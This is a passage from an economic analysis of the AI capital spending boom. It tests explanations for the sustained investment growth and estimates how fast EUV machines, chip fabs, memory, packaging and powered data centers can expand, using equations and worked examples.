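The simplest way to fix the model is to drop the assumption of a single shock. If firms close one third of the gap between their current and target stock each year, their spending implies a target of about $830 billion in 2024, $1.3 trillion in 2025, $2.5 trillion in 2026 and $3.6 trillion in 2027. The target would have had to grow by 46 to 89 percent a year.

Some rise in the target is plausible, since AI systems improved a great deal over these years. Wachter and Wachter also allow in their slides that part of the spending may anticipate later jumps. But one can fit any spending path by choosing a suitable series of targets, so this explanation needs evidence from outside the spending data. If firms were responding to fresh news, they should have revised their plans. In January 2026 the four largest companies planned to spend at least $640 billion during the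 year, and by October the figure was about $730 billion. The January plans already included about three quarters of the year's increase over calendar 2025.

Some of the later revision reflected higher costs rather than good news. When Meta raised its spending range by $10 billion in April, it gave higher component prices as the main reason. News that arrived during 2026 therefore explains little of that year's growth, though news from 2025 could explain much more.

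### A pipeline of slow projects

Perhaps firms made one big decision to expand around the start of 2024 and did most of the spending later. In that case, spending would rise as projects moved from planning into construction and equipment, and drop once they were finished. This explanation fits the data only if firms spend about 5 percent of the expansion money in the first year, 13 percent in the second, 34 percent in the third and 48 percent in the fourth.

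That is too slow for data centers. Large American projects take about three years from plan to completion, according to the Federal Reserve averages given earlier, so a wave of projects planned in early 2024 would be complete by the end of 2026. Spending should then fall back toward replacement levels in 2027, but the companies expect it to rise.

New commitments are better evidence than spending because they show when firms decide to invest. If firms had made a single early decision, commitments would have jumped once and then leveled off. Instead, Microsoft's leases on data centers that had not yet opened grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. Alphabet's purchase commitments were $332 billion in March 2026 and, by Fitzgerald's account, $924 billion in September, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same contracts. Firms were still making large new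 commitments more than two years into the boom. A construction pipeline cannot explain this growth, because it only delays the spending that follows each decision.

### Costs of changing the pace

Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans faced a similar puzzle in 2005. After a cut in interest rates, investment in the American economy builds up over several quarters, whereas quadratic costs imply an immediate peak. They made the cost depend on the change in investment:

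$$K_{t+1} = (1-\delta)K_t + \left[1 - \frac{\kappa}{2}\left(\frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}} - 1\right)^2\right] I_t$$

The term in square brackets is the share of spending that becomes usable capital. With $\kappa = 0.36$, the value that Lucca's formula gives for projects lasting a year and a half, raising investment by 98 percent in a year wastes 17 percent of the money. A jump from $150 billion to $1,200 billion, as in the frictionless model, would waste more than the entire amount spent, so firms have to raise investment in steps.

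This can explain why spending rises for years after a single shock, but the pattern of growth is harder to match. Each year's percentage growth in investment is approximately proportional to the discounted sum of the gaps between $q$ and its normal level in that year and all later years. That sum is largest just after the news and shrinks as the capital stock catches up, so growth should have been fastest in 2024. Instead, it rose from 51 percent in 2024 to 69 percent in 2025 and over 80 percent in 2026. The June estimates show growth first slowing in 2027, to 44 percent.

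It is also unclear what the cost consists of. Lucca's equivalence result means that data on total spending cannot distinguish this explanation from a pipeline of unfinished projects, but prices might distinguish it from a shortage of suppliers. If only changes in spending are expensive, any premium for fast delivery should disappear once spending levels off, even at a trillion dollars a year. If factories lack capacity, the premium should last until they can meet demand.

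### Money that arrives gradually

If firms wanted far more hardware in 2024 but had to wait for the cash, their spending should have followed their cash flow. The four largest companies were not short of cash in the early years. In the year to September 2025 they had $209 billion of free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, so they could have invested about 50% more without borrowing.

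A year later that figure had fallen to $62 billion, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. The four companies still raised their spending by 22 percent from one quarter to the next. Meta (2026) reported that its quarterly operating income fell 37 percent from a year earlier, while its capital expenditure rose 80 percent. Spending accelerated as cash ran down, whereas a cash limit would have slowed it.

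Money may matter more for Oracle. It expects to pay at most $70 billion of its $90–95 billion from its own cash, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report on Oracle's September 2026 earnings call. Customers cover part of the cost of its newest contracts by paying in advance or bringing their own hardware.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a slower financial channel. AI capital shifts income toward its owners, who save a large share of it, and their saving gradually lowers the interest rate and makes further investment cheaper. The process needs high valuations to start. Interest rates could help distinguish this explanation from Wachter and Wachter's model, in which the boom raises the risk-free rate by about half a percentage point. But wealth probably accumulates too slowly for this feedback to explain a tripling of spending in two years.

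### Suppliers that grow with their orders

The last repair makes the cost of speed depend on orders relative to suppliers' capacity $S$ instead of the buyers' own stock. The last unit then costs $1 + b\,I/S$, where $b$ sets how steeply the price rises. Buyers who value a unit at $q$ then order

$$I = \frac{q-1}{b}\,S$$

and if $q$ holds steady, investment grows exactly as fast as capacity. Firms could have wanted trillions of dollars of hardware from the start and received only what the factories and builders could deliver, a larger amount each year.

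This explanation predicts that buyers will sometimes spend less than they planned because deliveries are late. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending figure by $5 billion for that reason. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. The explanation also predicts that deliveries will jump when new sites open. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI computing capacity between June and August 2026, nearly three times the previous quarter's amount.

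GPU rents rose, so firms must have kept raising their target capacity faster than suppliers could add it. With a fixed target, each year's new hardware would have brought firms closer to it, and $q$ and rents would have fallen. SemiAnalysis recorded a rise in H100 rents in early 2026. Oracle told investors that every GPU contract expiring in its summer quarter was renewed or resold at 20 percent above the original price, although most of those chips were at least four years old.

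## How fast can chip production grow?

If orders can grow only as fast as suppliers' capacity, a model needs a growth rate for that capacity. An AI chip passes through a chain of specialized producers before it reaches a data center, and the producers at the start of the chain generally take the longest to expand.

### EUV machines

Chipmakers print the finest layers of an advanced chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project a pattern of light onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. ASML (2026) reported in July that it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to increase that by 30 percent in 2027 and was studying another 30 percent increase for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts the resulting capacity at about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

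ASML recently took about 22 weeks to assemble an EUV machine, from the start of clean-room work to shipping, and wants to cut this to 15 or 16 weeks, partly by testing less, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. That would let the same assembly bays produce about 40 percent more machines a year, if the parts arrive. New customers wait much longer than the assembly time, because ASML had sold nearly all its 2027 output by July 2026, so a new customer could expect to wait until 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers now want to order for 2029 and 2030.

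How much AI hardware does one machine support? Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, worked this out in a March 2026 interview. To fill a gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips, fabs (chip plants) must process about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer technology, 6,000 of 5-nanometer technology and 170,000 of memory. The nanometer figures are names for generations of chip technology, and smaller means newer. A 3-nanometer wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, so making one gigawatt of chips in a year takes

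$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} \approx 3.4$$

machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

### Fabs

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, for designers such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Its output of wafers of all kinds rose 30 percent, from 3.3 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about 4.3 million a year later, according to All About Industries. The newest lines are growing faster from a small base. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that TSMC plans to expand its capacity for 2-nanometer chips and the generation after them by 70 percent a year through 2028.

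TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reached its target. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the October 2026 earnings call that the company had dropped this practice for 3-nanometer chips. New 3-nanometer fabs should start volume production in Taiwan in early 2027 and early 2028, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production, which eases the 3-nanometer shortage but reduces the supply of 5-nanometer chips.

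*GATE* takes its fab construction times from VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021). The 635 projects in that study took an average of 682 days, or just under two years, with regional averages ranging from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. The averages exclude time spent on permits and other preparation, as well as extensions to existing fabs.

Newer figures come from Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives them for Taiwan and the United States, and TechSpot adds Europe. Exyte's times include permits and design:

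| | VerWey: construction start to production | Exyte: permits and design to production |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19 months |
| Europe (VerWey includes the Middle East) | 23 months | 34 months |
| United States (VerWey for 2010–2020) | 30 months | 38 months |

VerWey's average therefore still holds for Taiwan but is too short for the West. TSMC's latest plan fits this pattern. TSMC announced the Taiwanese fab due in early 2028 in October 2026, 15 to 20 months before production. The fab will join an existing cluster of TSMC plants in Tainan, where much of the groundwork was probably already in place.

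*TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) quotes Wei as saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. If output rises in a straight line during that second period, the fab produces half of what it would at full capacity, which is equivalent to all of its capacity arriving 2.5 to 4 years after construction starts. A model that adds a fab's whole capacity after two years therefore adds chips too early.

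In VerWey's data, the United States and China both built fabs faster in the decade when they built more, whereas a convex adjustment cost would suggest that fabs take longer when a region builds many at once. American projects fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while the average construction time rose by 38 percent. China built 75 fabs in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average time fell by about ten weeks. Builders may learn from practice, as TechSpot's account of Taiwan's advantage suggests, but chipmakers also choose places where they can build quickly.

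### Memory, packaging and servers

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Their fabs take about as long to build as TSMC's, and the companies cannot switch existing lines to HBM without hurting other customers. A commenter on SemiWiki, discussing a SemiAnalysis article, says that HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits. Moving a tenth of all memory wafers to HBM would therefore cut the supply of ordinary memory by a tenth and yield only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM as were lost.

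Memory makers are buying equipment quickly. ASML expects its memory business to grow 75 percent, according to StatementDog's transcript of ASML's July earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Part of this growth will not produce more memory, because newer designs need more EUV layers per wafer. By Patel's count, each extra layer on the memory wafers adds 170,000 EUV passes per gigawatt, so the same chips need 8.5 percent more EUV capacity.

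Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC controls the leading packaging process and has less spare capacity in packaging than in making wafers, according to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*. Patel agrees that packaging limited AI chip output a couple of years ago but considers it much simpler than making wafers, with a shorter lead time. Packaging may therefore be scarce now and still catch up with demand before the fabs do. TSMC plans to build 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad.

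Server production can expand faster than any other stage of the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that buyers take six months to obtain chips, which includes much of this stage. According to Patel, TSMC checked that circuit-board makers such as the Chinese company Victory Giant had enough capacity before it gave Nvidia more wafers. The reported rise in Nvidia's server prices came from a memory shortage earlier in the supply chain.

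### From fabs to the compute stock

A model can represent the chain in two stages. Spending on fabs raises capacity after a delay. Capacity then produces a yearly flow of chips, and that flow builds the stock:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + B_{t-L}, \qquad N_t = e_t\,\sigma_t\,S_t, \qquad Q_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,Q_t + N_t$$

$S_t$ is the number of wafers that fabs can process in a year, and $B_{t-L}$ is the capacity that chipmakers began building $L$ years earlier. $\sigma_t$ is the share of wafers that go to AI, and $e_t$ is the computing power from each wafer. As before, $N_t$ is new hardware and $Q_t$ is the compute stock.

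Dividing the last equation by $Q_t$ shows why the stock cannot outgrow production for long:

$$\frac{Q_{t+1}}{Q_t} = 1 - \delta + \frac{N_t}{Q_t}$$

The stock of chips can keep growing 2.2-fold a year only if production also grows 2.2-fold a year, keeping the ratio of production to stock constant. A young industry can exceed this pace for a while because its stock is small. If production then grows at a steady 30 percent a year, the stock's growth rate gradually falls toward 30 percent.

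Growth in the flow has three sources, which multiply:

$$\frac{N_{t+1}}{N_t} = \frac{S_{t+1}}{S_t} \times \frac{\sigma_{t+1}}{\sigma_t} \times \frac{e_{t+1}}{e_t}$$

Chip manufacturing capacity and computing power per wafer can keep growing for many years, but the share of capacity used for AI chips cannot pass 100 percent. As an invented example, suppose that this share rises from 20 to 50 percent over three years, a one-time gain that alone would raise production by 36 percent a year while it lasts. If capacity also grows 30 percent a year and computing power per wafer 40 percent, production grows about 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports for chip sales. Once the share settles at 50 percent, the same progress in fabs and chip design raises production only 1.8-fold a year. Extending recent growth in chip sales into the 2030s therefore assumes that something will replace the rising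 share as a source of growth.

Patel thinks the shift of chip production from phones and personal computers to AI is over. Phones and personal computers used to take most of the industry's output, but Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. TSMC's sales suggest that a little production could still shift. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and ordinary server processors, made up 68 percent of its revenue, and smartphones made up 21 percent. If TSMC replaced all its phone chips with high-performance computing chips at the same revenue per wafer, its high-performance computing revenue would see a one-time increase of 1.3-fold.

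### When one part is missing

The simplest way to combine several scarce inputs is the fixed-proportions rule, under which the scarcest one sets output. With Patel's figures, the gigawatts of chips that the industry can make in a year are

$$N = \min\left(\frac{W_3}{55{,}000},\ \frac{W_5}{6{,}000},\ \frac{M}{170{,}000}\right)$$

where $W_3$ and $W_5$ are the 3- and 5-nanometer wafers available for AI and $M$ is the memory wafers. Packaging and circuit boards would add further terms. With 1.1 million 3-nanometer wafers, there are enough processors for 20 gigawatts. If there are only 2.55 million memory wafers, output stops at 15 gigawatts and a quarter of the processors have no memory. Another 3-nanometer fab would then add nothing.

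Designers can soften the rule by using less of whatever is scarce. They might give each chip less memory, accept slower memory of a cheaper kind, or keep a design on 5-nanometer technology. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution $\varepsilon$, where zero means fixed proportions. For two equally important inputs, $X$ and $Y$, output is

$$N = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon} + \tfrac{1}{2}Y^{(\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon}\right]^{\varepsilon/(\varepsilon-1)}$$

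If the inputs start in equal amounts, doubling $X$ alone raises output by a third when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and by 17 percent when it is 0.2. Within a year, $\varepsilon$ is probably close to zero, because engineers have already fixed the design of the chips on order. Over several years, they can design around a shortage they expect to last.

Only some of these shortages show up in prices. Patel expects memory makers to double or triple their prices again. But TSMC's Wei has promised to avoid sudden price rises, according to Tom's Hardware, and Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their performance improved. Customers would hardly notice a larger increase from ASML. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center costs about $50 billion. Doubling the machines' price would therefore add at most 2.4 percent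 to the data center's cost, and less once the machines' cost is spread over their many years of use.

TSMC and ASML make customers wait rather than raising prices enough to match demand to supply. In Patel's reconstruction, Google asked TSMC for many more wafers in late 2025 and learned that it could have perhaps 5 to 10 percent more in 2026. Adjustment costs estimated from the prices of wafers and EUV machines would therefore look low and wrongly suggest that production can expand easily.

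### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, uses a count of EUV machines to check how much AI hardware the world could have by 2031. It projects that AI data center capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to 373 gigawatts by 2031. Yearly growth slows from a historical 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. The slowdown to 2.2-fold has already happened, based on Epoch AI's chip sales data, while the further slowdown is a projection.

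Europe 2031 follows Patel in assuming about 700 EUV machines by 2031, up from Patel's count of 250 to 300 already in use. It estimates that these machines could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI hardware from 2026 onwards. Linear growth from Patel's starting count to 700 machines at the end of 2031 gives 2,850 to 3,000 machine-years, or 814 to 857 gigawatts at 3.5 machine-years per gigawatt, which is within that range. The forecast then assumes that half of EUV capacity goes to AI, which leaves 390 to 430 gigawatts, and describes its estimate of 373 gigawatts as "within this conservative upper bound".

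The margin depends on the date. If growth slows smoothly from 2.2-fold in 2026 to 1.25-fold in 2030, the 30 gigawatts become 376 by the end of 2030, almost exactly the forecast. A sixth year of growth would exceed it. Meeting the forecast by the end of 2030, however, leaves only five years to produce the additional chips. If the number of machines reaches 700 by then, as Patel expects, half their capacity yields about 350 gigawatts over those years. With the original 30, that is just enough if nobody retires old chips.

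The table compares the smooth slowdown with a simpler path in which chip production starts at the same level and grows 30 percent a year, about as fast as TSMC's wafer output and ASML's planned capacity. Neither path subtracts retired hardware.

| Year | Smooth slowdown: added (GW) | Stock at end (GW) | Production up 30% a year: added (GW) | Stock at end (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 36 | 66 | 36 | 66 |
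| 2027 | 60 | 126 | 47 | 113 |
| 2028 | 83 | 209 | 61 | 174 |
| 2029 | 92 | 301 | 79 | 253 |
| 2030 | 75 | 376 | 103 | 356 |

The totals differ by only 5 percent, so 373 gigawatts looks reasonable. The shape of the slowdown is less convincing. The smooth path requires about 60 percent of EUV capacity in 2028, more than the assumed half, and its additions fall in 2030 while the number of machines is still rising. Retirements could explain part of that fall, since some of the year's chips would replace old ones. On the simpler path, production in 2030 is close to what half of 700 machines can make in a year, and the stock is still growing 1.4-fold.

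Measuring chip production in gigawatts also leaves out improvements in chip efficiency. If new chips perform 30 percent more operations per watt each year, production that grows 30 percent a year in gigawatts grows 69 percent a year in computing power. A modeller who measures the compute stock in operations should therefore not use 1.25-fold as the stock's growth rate.

### Could suppliers expand faster?

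In March 2026, Patel thought that even a very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to only a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. In July, ASML was studying a plan to reach about 110 a year in 2028, and in October it was looking for ways to exceed that. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) notes that the expansion requires no new clean rooms. In September, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, which could support later growth.

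TSMC has also increased its investment plans. It spent about $41 billion on plants and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, a range it had raised to $60–64 billion by October. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion. New competitors may eventually add capacity, but slowly. Elon Musk's planned Terafab is meant to start making chips around 2029, according to TrendForce.

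More EUV machines would only modestly raise total output through 2031. If ASML reached 110 machines a year in 2028 and stayed there, the fleet would grow to about 865 by the end of 2031. Its theoretical output from 2026 to 2031 would be about 930 gigawatts, 12 percent above the midpoint of the reconstructed Europe 2031 range. If ASML instead kept expanding by 30 percent every year, the total would be about 1,010 gigawatts, or 21 percent above the midpoint. Most of the extra machines would arrive too late to make many chips by 2031, but they would raise yearly capacity by almost half by then, which matters a great deal for later growth.

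Some limits are also outside ASML's control. The optics for its machines come mainly from Carl Zeiss, and the light source fires a laser three times at each tiny droplet of molten tin. Patel says the suppliers of these parts have not tried to expand on a large scale and would need a long time to do so. Longport reports that he considers clean-room space in fabs a tighter limit than EUV machines for 2026 and 2027. By 2027, the machines may also limit TSMC. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an estimate from the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC will get 38 of that year's 88 machines and could use about 45.

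### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers near the start of the chain face the largest swings in demand. If fabs that can process 1,000 wafers a day expand by 30 percent, they order equipment for another 300. If growth then slows to 10 percent, they order equipment for only 130 more, so equipment sales fall by 57 percent although chip production is still rising. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) warns of such a "bullwhip correction" in the data center supply chain, perhaps after outside funding tightens.

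Forecasts of AI's power demand also differ widely. The study projects that the world's data centers will reach almost 350 gigawatts by 2035, with AI taking nearly 60 percent of the load, or about 210 gigawatts. Europe 2031 forecasts nearly twice as much for AI several years earlier. A fab that TSMC approves in 2026 might not reach full output until 2030, so TSMC has to choose between such forecasts now.

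Longer chip lifetimes add to the risk. If the compute stock stopped growing at 373 gigawatts, chipmakers would sell only replacements. With a four-year chip life, they would sell about 93 gigawatts a year, enough to use most of the capacity in the table's 2030 row. With a nine-year life, near the top of the estimates given earlier, they would sell about 41 gigawatts a year, and more than half of that capacity would be idle.

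Because of these worries, TSMC sends its own staff to check that American data centers are on schedule and will have power. Patel says TSMC prefers to allocate capacity to ordinary server processors over Amazon's AI chips because demand for the processors is steadier. Wei also rejects expanding to keep rivals out. "We prepare capacity to meet customers' demand, not because of our competitor," he said, as quoted in Culpium's *TSMC to Musk*.

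Some shortage is rational even for a supplier who expects the boom to continue. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $40 a year whether or not anyone uses it, and brings in $100 when someone does. The supplier should keep adding units until the chance that a customer needs the last one falls to 40 percent. If customers must also pay $20 for capacity they reserve and then don't use, the break-even chance $p$ solves

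$$100p + 20(1-p) = 40$$

which gives 25 percent, so the supplier builds more. ASML's customers began making down payments in the second quarter of 2026, and Morningstar credits these with giving ASML the confidence to expand.

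## How fast can powered data centers be added?

Chips can't run until they are in a building with cooling and electricity, and the electricity usually takes longest to get. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts construction of the building shell at 18–24 months in most American markets and the average wait for power at four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. The largest AI sites have opened much sooner, often by generating their own electricity at first.

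### From land to first operation

OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas is an 875-acre site that will cost about $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A developer of such a site first needs land and permits. The utility studies whether the local grid can carry the load and which lines need strengthening. The site then needs a substation, which links it to high-voltage lines, and transformers, which lower the voltage. Meanwhile, builders clear the ground, put up the shell and install cooling equipment. The racks of chips go in last.

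Power and construction can proceed in parallel, so the slower of the two sets the finish date:

$$T = T_{\text{land}} + \max\left(T_{\text{building}} + T_{\text{racks}},\ T_{\text{power}}\right)$$

Suppose that, once a site has land and permits, building the shell takes 21 months, installing the racks takes another five, and getting grid power takes 48 months in parallel. The site opens after 48 months, even if the contractor finishes the shell six months early. If on-site gas turbines can supply power after 18 months, the site opens after 26, and the building becomes the binding constraint.

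Abilene took the second route. The project got its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The first chips arrived in June 2025, and the first phase was running about 16 months after construction began. Large campuses open a few buildings at a time, so computing power rises in jumps. In Epoch AI's records, Abilene's computing power stayed flat from December 2025 until at least late March 2026, then doubled by late May. It had doubled again by late November, about two and a half years after construction began. By that point, the campus had 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) with cooling and other overhead.

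A developer can save time by reusing an old industrial site. OpenAI's project in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw grid power through a substation that already serves a Foxconn plant, but Epoch AI expects the project to reach no more than 0.3 GW.

### Measured build times

Epoch AI dates each project from satellite images, permits and company statements, and counts the first visible land clearing or construction as the start. If nothing shows when a building started running, Epoch AI assumes it started 150 days after the roof was finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It estimates a site's power from the size of its cooling equipment. These estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, although they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever Epoch AI could check them.

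Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for sites to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. The range included forecasts, because none of the sites had reached 1 GW yet. Epoch AI expected five of them to reach it in the first seven months of 2026. The last column below compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later figures, converted from computing power to total site power, so the results are approximate.

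| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW around March |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About 0.6 GW in early April, past 1 GW by late November |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 GW in late November |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | Below about 0.7 GW in late November |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July 2026 | About 0.5 GW in late May, past 1 GW by late November |

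At least four of the five sites were late, and the fifth, Abilene, may have been too. The one-year minimum came from xAI's own schedule for Colossus 2, which was only half built after about 14 months. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus may be due to a change in measurement, since Epoch AI had credited the site with more computing power in May than is consistent with its November ranking. Despite these delays, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, by Epoch AI's count.

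Phillips-Robins and colleagues used the same database to compare sites by power source. Projects that relied mainly on their own generators took an average of 13 months from the start to their first operational phase, and grid-powered projects took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for a typical future project, because the database may overrepresent unusually fast sites and grid waits are growing. They allow another year for the whole site to become operational.

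Smaller projects may not be quicker to build. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due in 2025, which the company monitored by satellite. The median build was five months shorter than in earlier data, and large campuses finished as fast as small ones or faster. If that holds, the rule of one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute overstates the delay from building bigger sites. But large campuses made up 94 percent of the sample, so there were few small projects for comparison.

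Although construction has become faster, annual capacity additions have not increased. SynMax estimates that the US added about 11 GW in 2025. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totaling over 30 GW, but in April SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to open that year. Figures from the research firm Sightline, reported by TechSpot, are lower, with around 5 GW under construction for 2026 and another 16 GW showing no clear sign of progress. Because projects take 12 to 18 months to build, most that had not started could not open in 2026.

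The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database had 19.6 GW of capacity in late November 2026. In September, the database covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. If that share still held and the other sites used as much power for the same computing, the world had about 45 GW of AI data centers. The Europe 2031 chip forecast implies 66 GW by the end of the year. Chips that customers have bought but not yet switched on explain some of the gap, and older chips at the uncounted sites probably use more power than this estimate assumes. Even so, the gap hints that chips may be arriving faster than powered buildings.

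### Transformers, turbines and electricians

Large transformers take an average of more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers build each one to order and lack skilled workers, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A developer who waits for the grid study before ordering a transformer can therefore finish the building before it can receive power.

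Estimates for gas turbines vary more. Analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large turbines, of about 50 megawatts or more, take two to three years or longer. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites waits of four to seven years. The estimates probably differ because waits depend on the turbine model and the customer's place in line. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, says it has sold out through 2028, while smaller turbines are available sooner.

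Reports describe labor shortages but give no measured wait for workers. Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026) describes a lack of electricians, pipe fitters and other skilled workers. In the SynMax analysis behind that article, nearly 40 percent of the American projects due in 2026 were more than three months behind schedule.

### Two kinds of queue

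The best-known waiting times for grid connections are for power plants, not data centers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) uses "interconnection queue" to mean a list of proposed power plants being studied before they can connect to the grid. The studies determine what new equipment the grid would need and how much of it each project must pay for. Data centers request power through a separate process, usually with the local utility, and there is no comparable national record of how long they wait.

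Power plants that began operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That figure mostly describes connection requests made around 2021, so it will be slow to reflect any recent improvement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate only 30 months for a grid-powered data center, but they count from the announcement or the start of construction, when the developer may already have spent months arranging power.

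The two queues are linked because many new data centers eventually need new power plants. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, largely because of data centers. Its July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply for that year, according to Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*.

A long queue does not prove that building is slow. If every project is eventually built and the queue is steady,

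$$\text{queue length} = \text{completions per year} \times \text{average wait}$$

A grid that has 100 GW in its queue and completes 50 GW a year has an average wait of two years, while a grid that has 20 GW in its queue and completes 4 GW a year has an average wait of five years.

Applied directly to the United States, the formula gives a figure that is far too high. The national queue of power plants held about 2,300 GW, down from a peak of 2,600 GW in 2023, according to Clean Power Press (2025). With a five-year wait, completions would have to be 460 GW a year, nearly as much power as the whole country uses on average. Most of these plants will never be built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13 percent of the capacity developers requested between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024, and that developers had withdrawn 77 percent.

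With withdrawals, the formula needs a second term:

$$\text{queue length} = C\,W_C + X\,W_X$$

$C$ is the capacity completed each year, $X$ is the capacity withdrawn each year, and $W_C$ and $W_X$ are the average times those projects spend in the queue. Suppose a grid completes 10 GW a year, after an average of four years in the queue, and developers withdraw another 40 GW a year, after an average of three. The queue is then 160 GW, and dividing it by annual completions would give an estimated wait of 16 years. If a new deposit leads developers to withdraw the same projects after six months, the queue shrinks to 60 GW. The successful projects still take four years, unless the grid operator's staff now get to them sooner.

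Data center requests also include many duplicates, because a developer may ask several utilities for power and build at only one site. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of the requests disappear when developers have to pay. SynMax's count of announced projects also shrank by two-thirds.

American regulators have mainly reformed the queue for power plants. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 2023 replaced studies of individual projects with studies of groups and gave priority to projects that are ready to build. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said the reforms may have contributed, according to the American Public Power Association. Developers withdrew another 245 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi. Over the same six months, gas capacity in the queue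 rose 23 percent to 305 GW. Texas has long connected plants faster than other states, in two to three years, by letting them start before all grid upgrades are complete and cutting their output when lines are overloaded.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that data centers take 34 months from project approval to first operation in Britain and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. These figures average on-site and grid power together. Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain. The British government hopes that its AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning approval and grid access, will shorten the wait by up to five years.

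### Three ways to put this in a model

The fixed delay described earlier works for a single project that already has a place in line for power, but not when many developers start at once and there aren't enough transformers for all of them.

A fixed yearly cap on new capacity has the opposite fault, because it becomes too strict over time. If the United States has 50 GW of data centers and can add 10 GW a year, capacity grows 20 percent in the first year but only 11 percent in the fifth. A constant limit is realistic for a year or two, but the cap should rise later as turbine makers expand.

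Crosier and colleagues let completions arrive at random and let an investor pay to make them more frequent. Their model describes power plants in Texas, with data centers arriving at random as customers, but the same method could describe data centers. If the investor chooses an average of $\lambda$ completions a year, the cost is

$$C(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{\beta}}{\beta} + \rho\lambda$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply costs rise and $\rho$ is the cost of the first bit of effort. The best choice is

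$$\lambda^* = (\Delta v - \rho)^{1/(\beta-1)}$$

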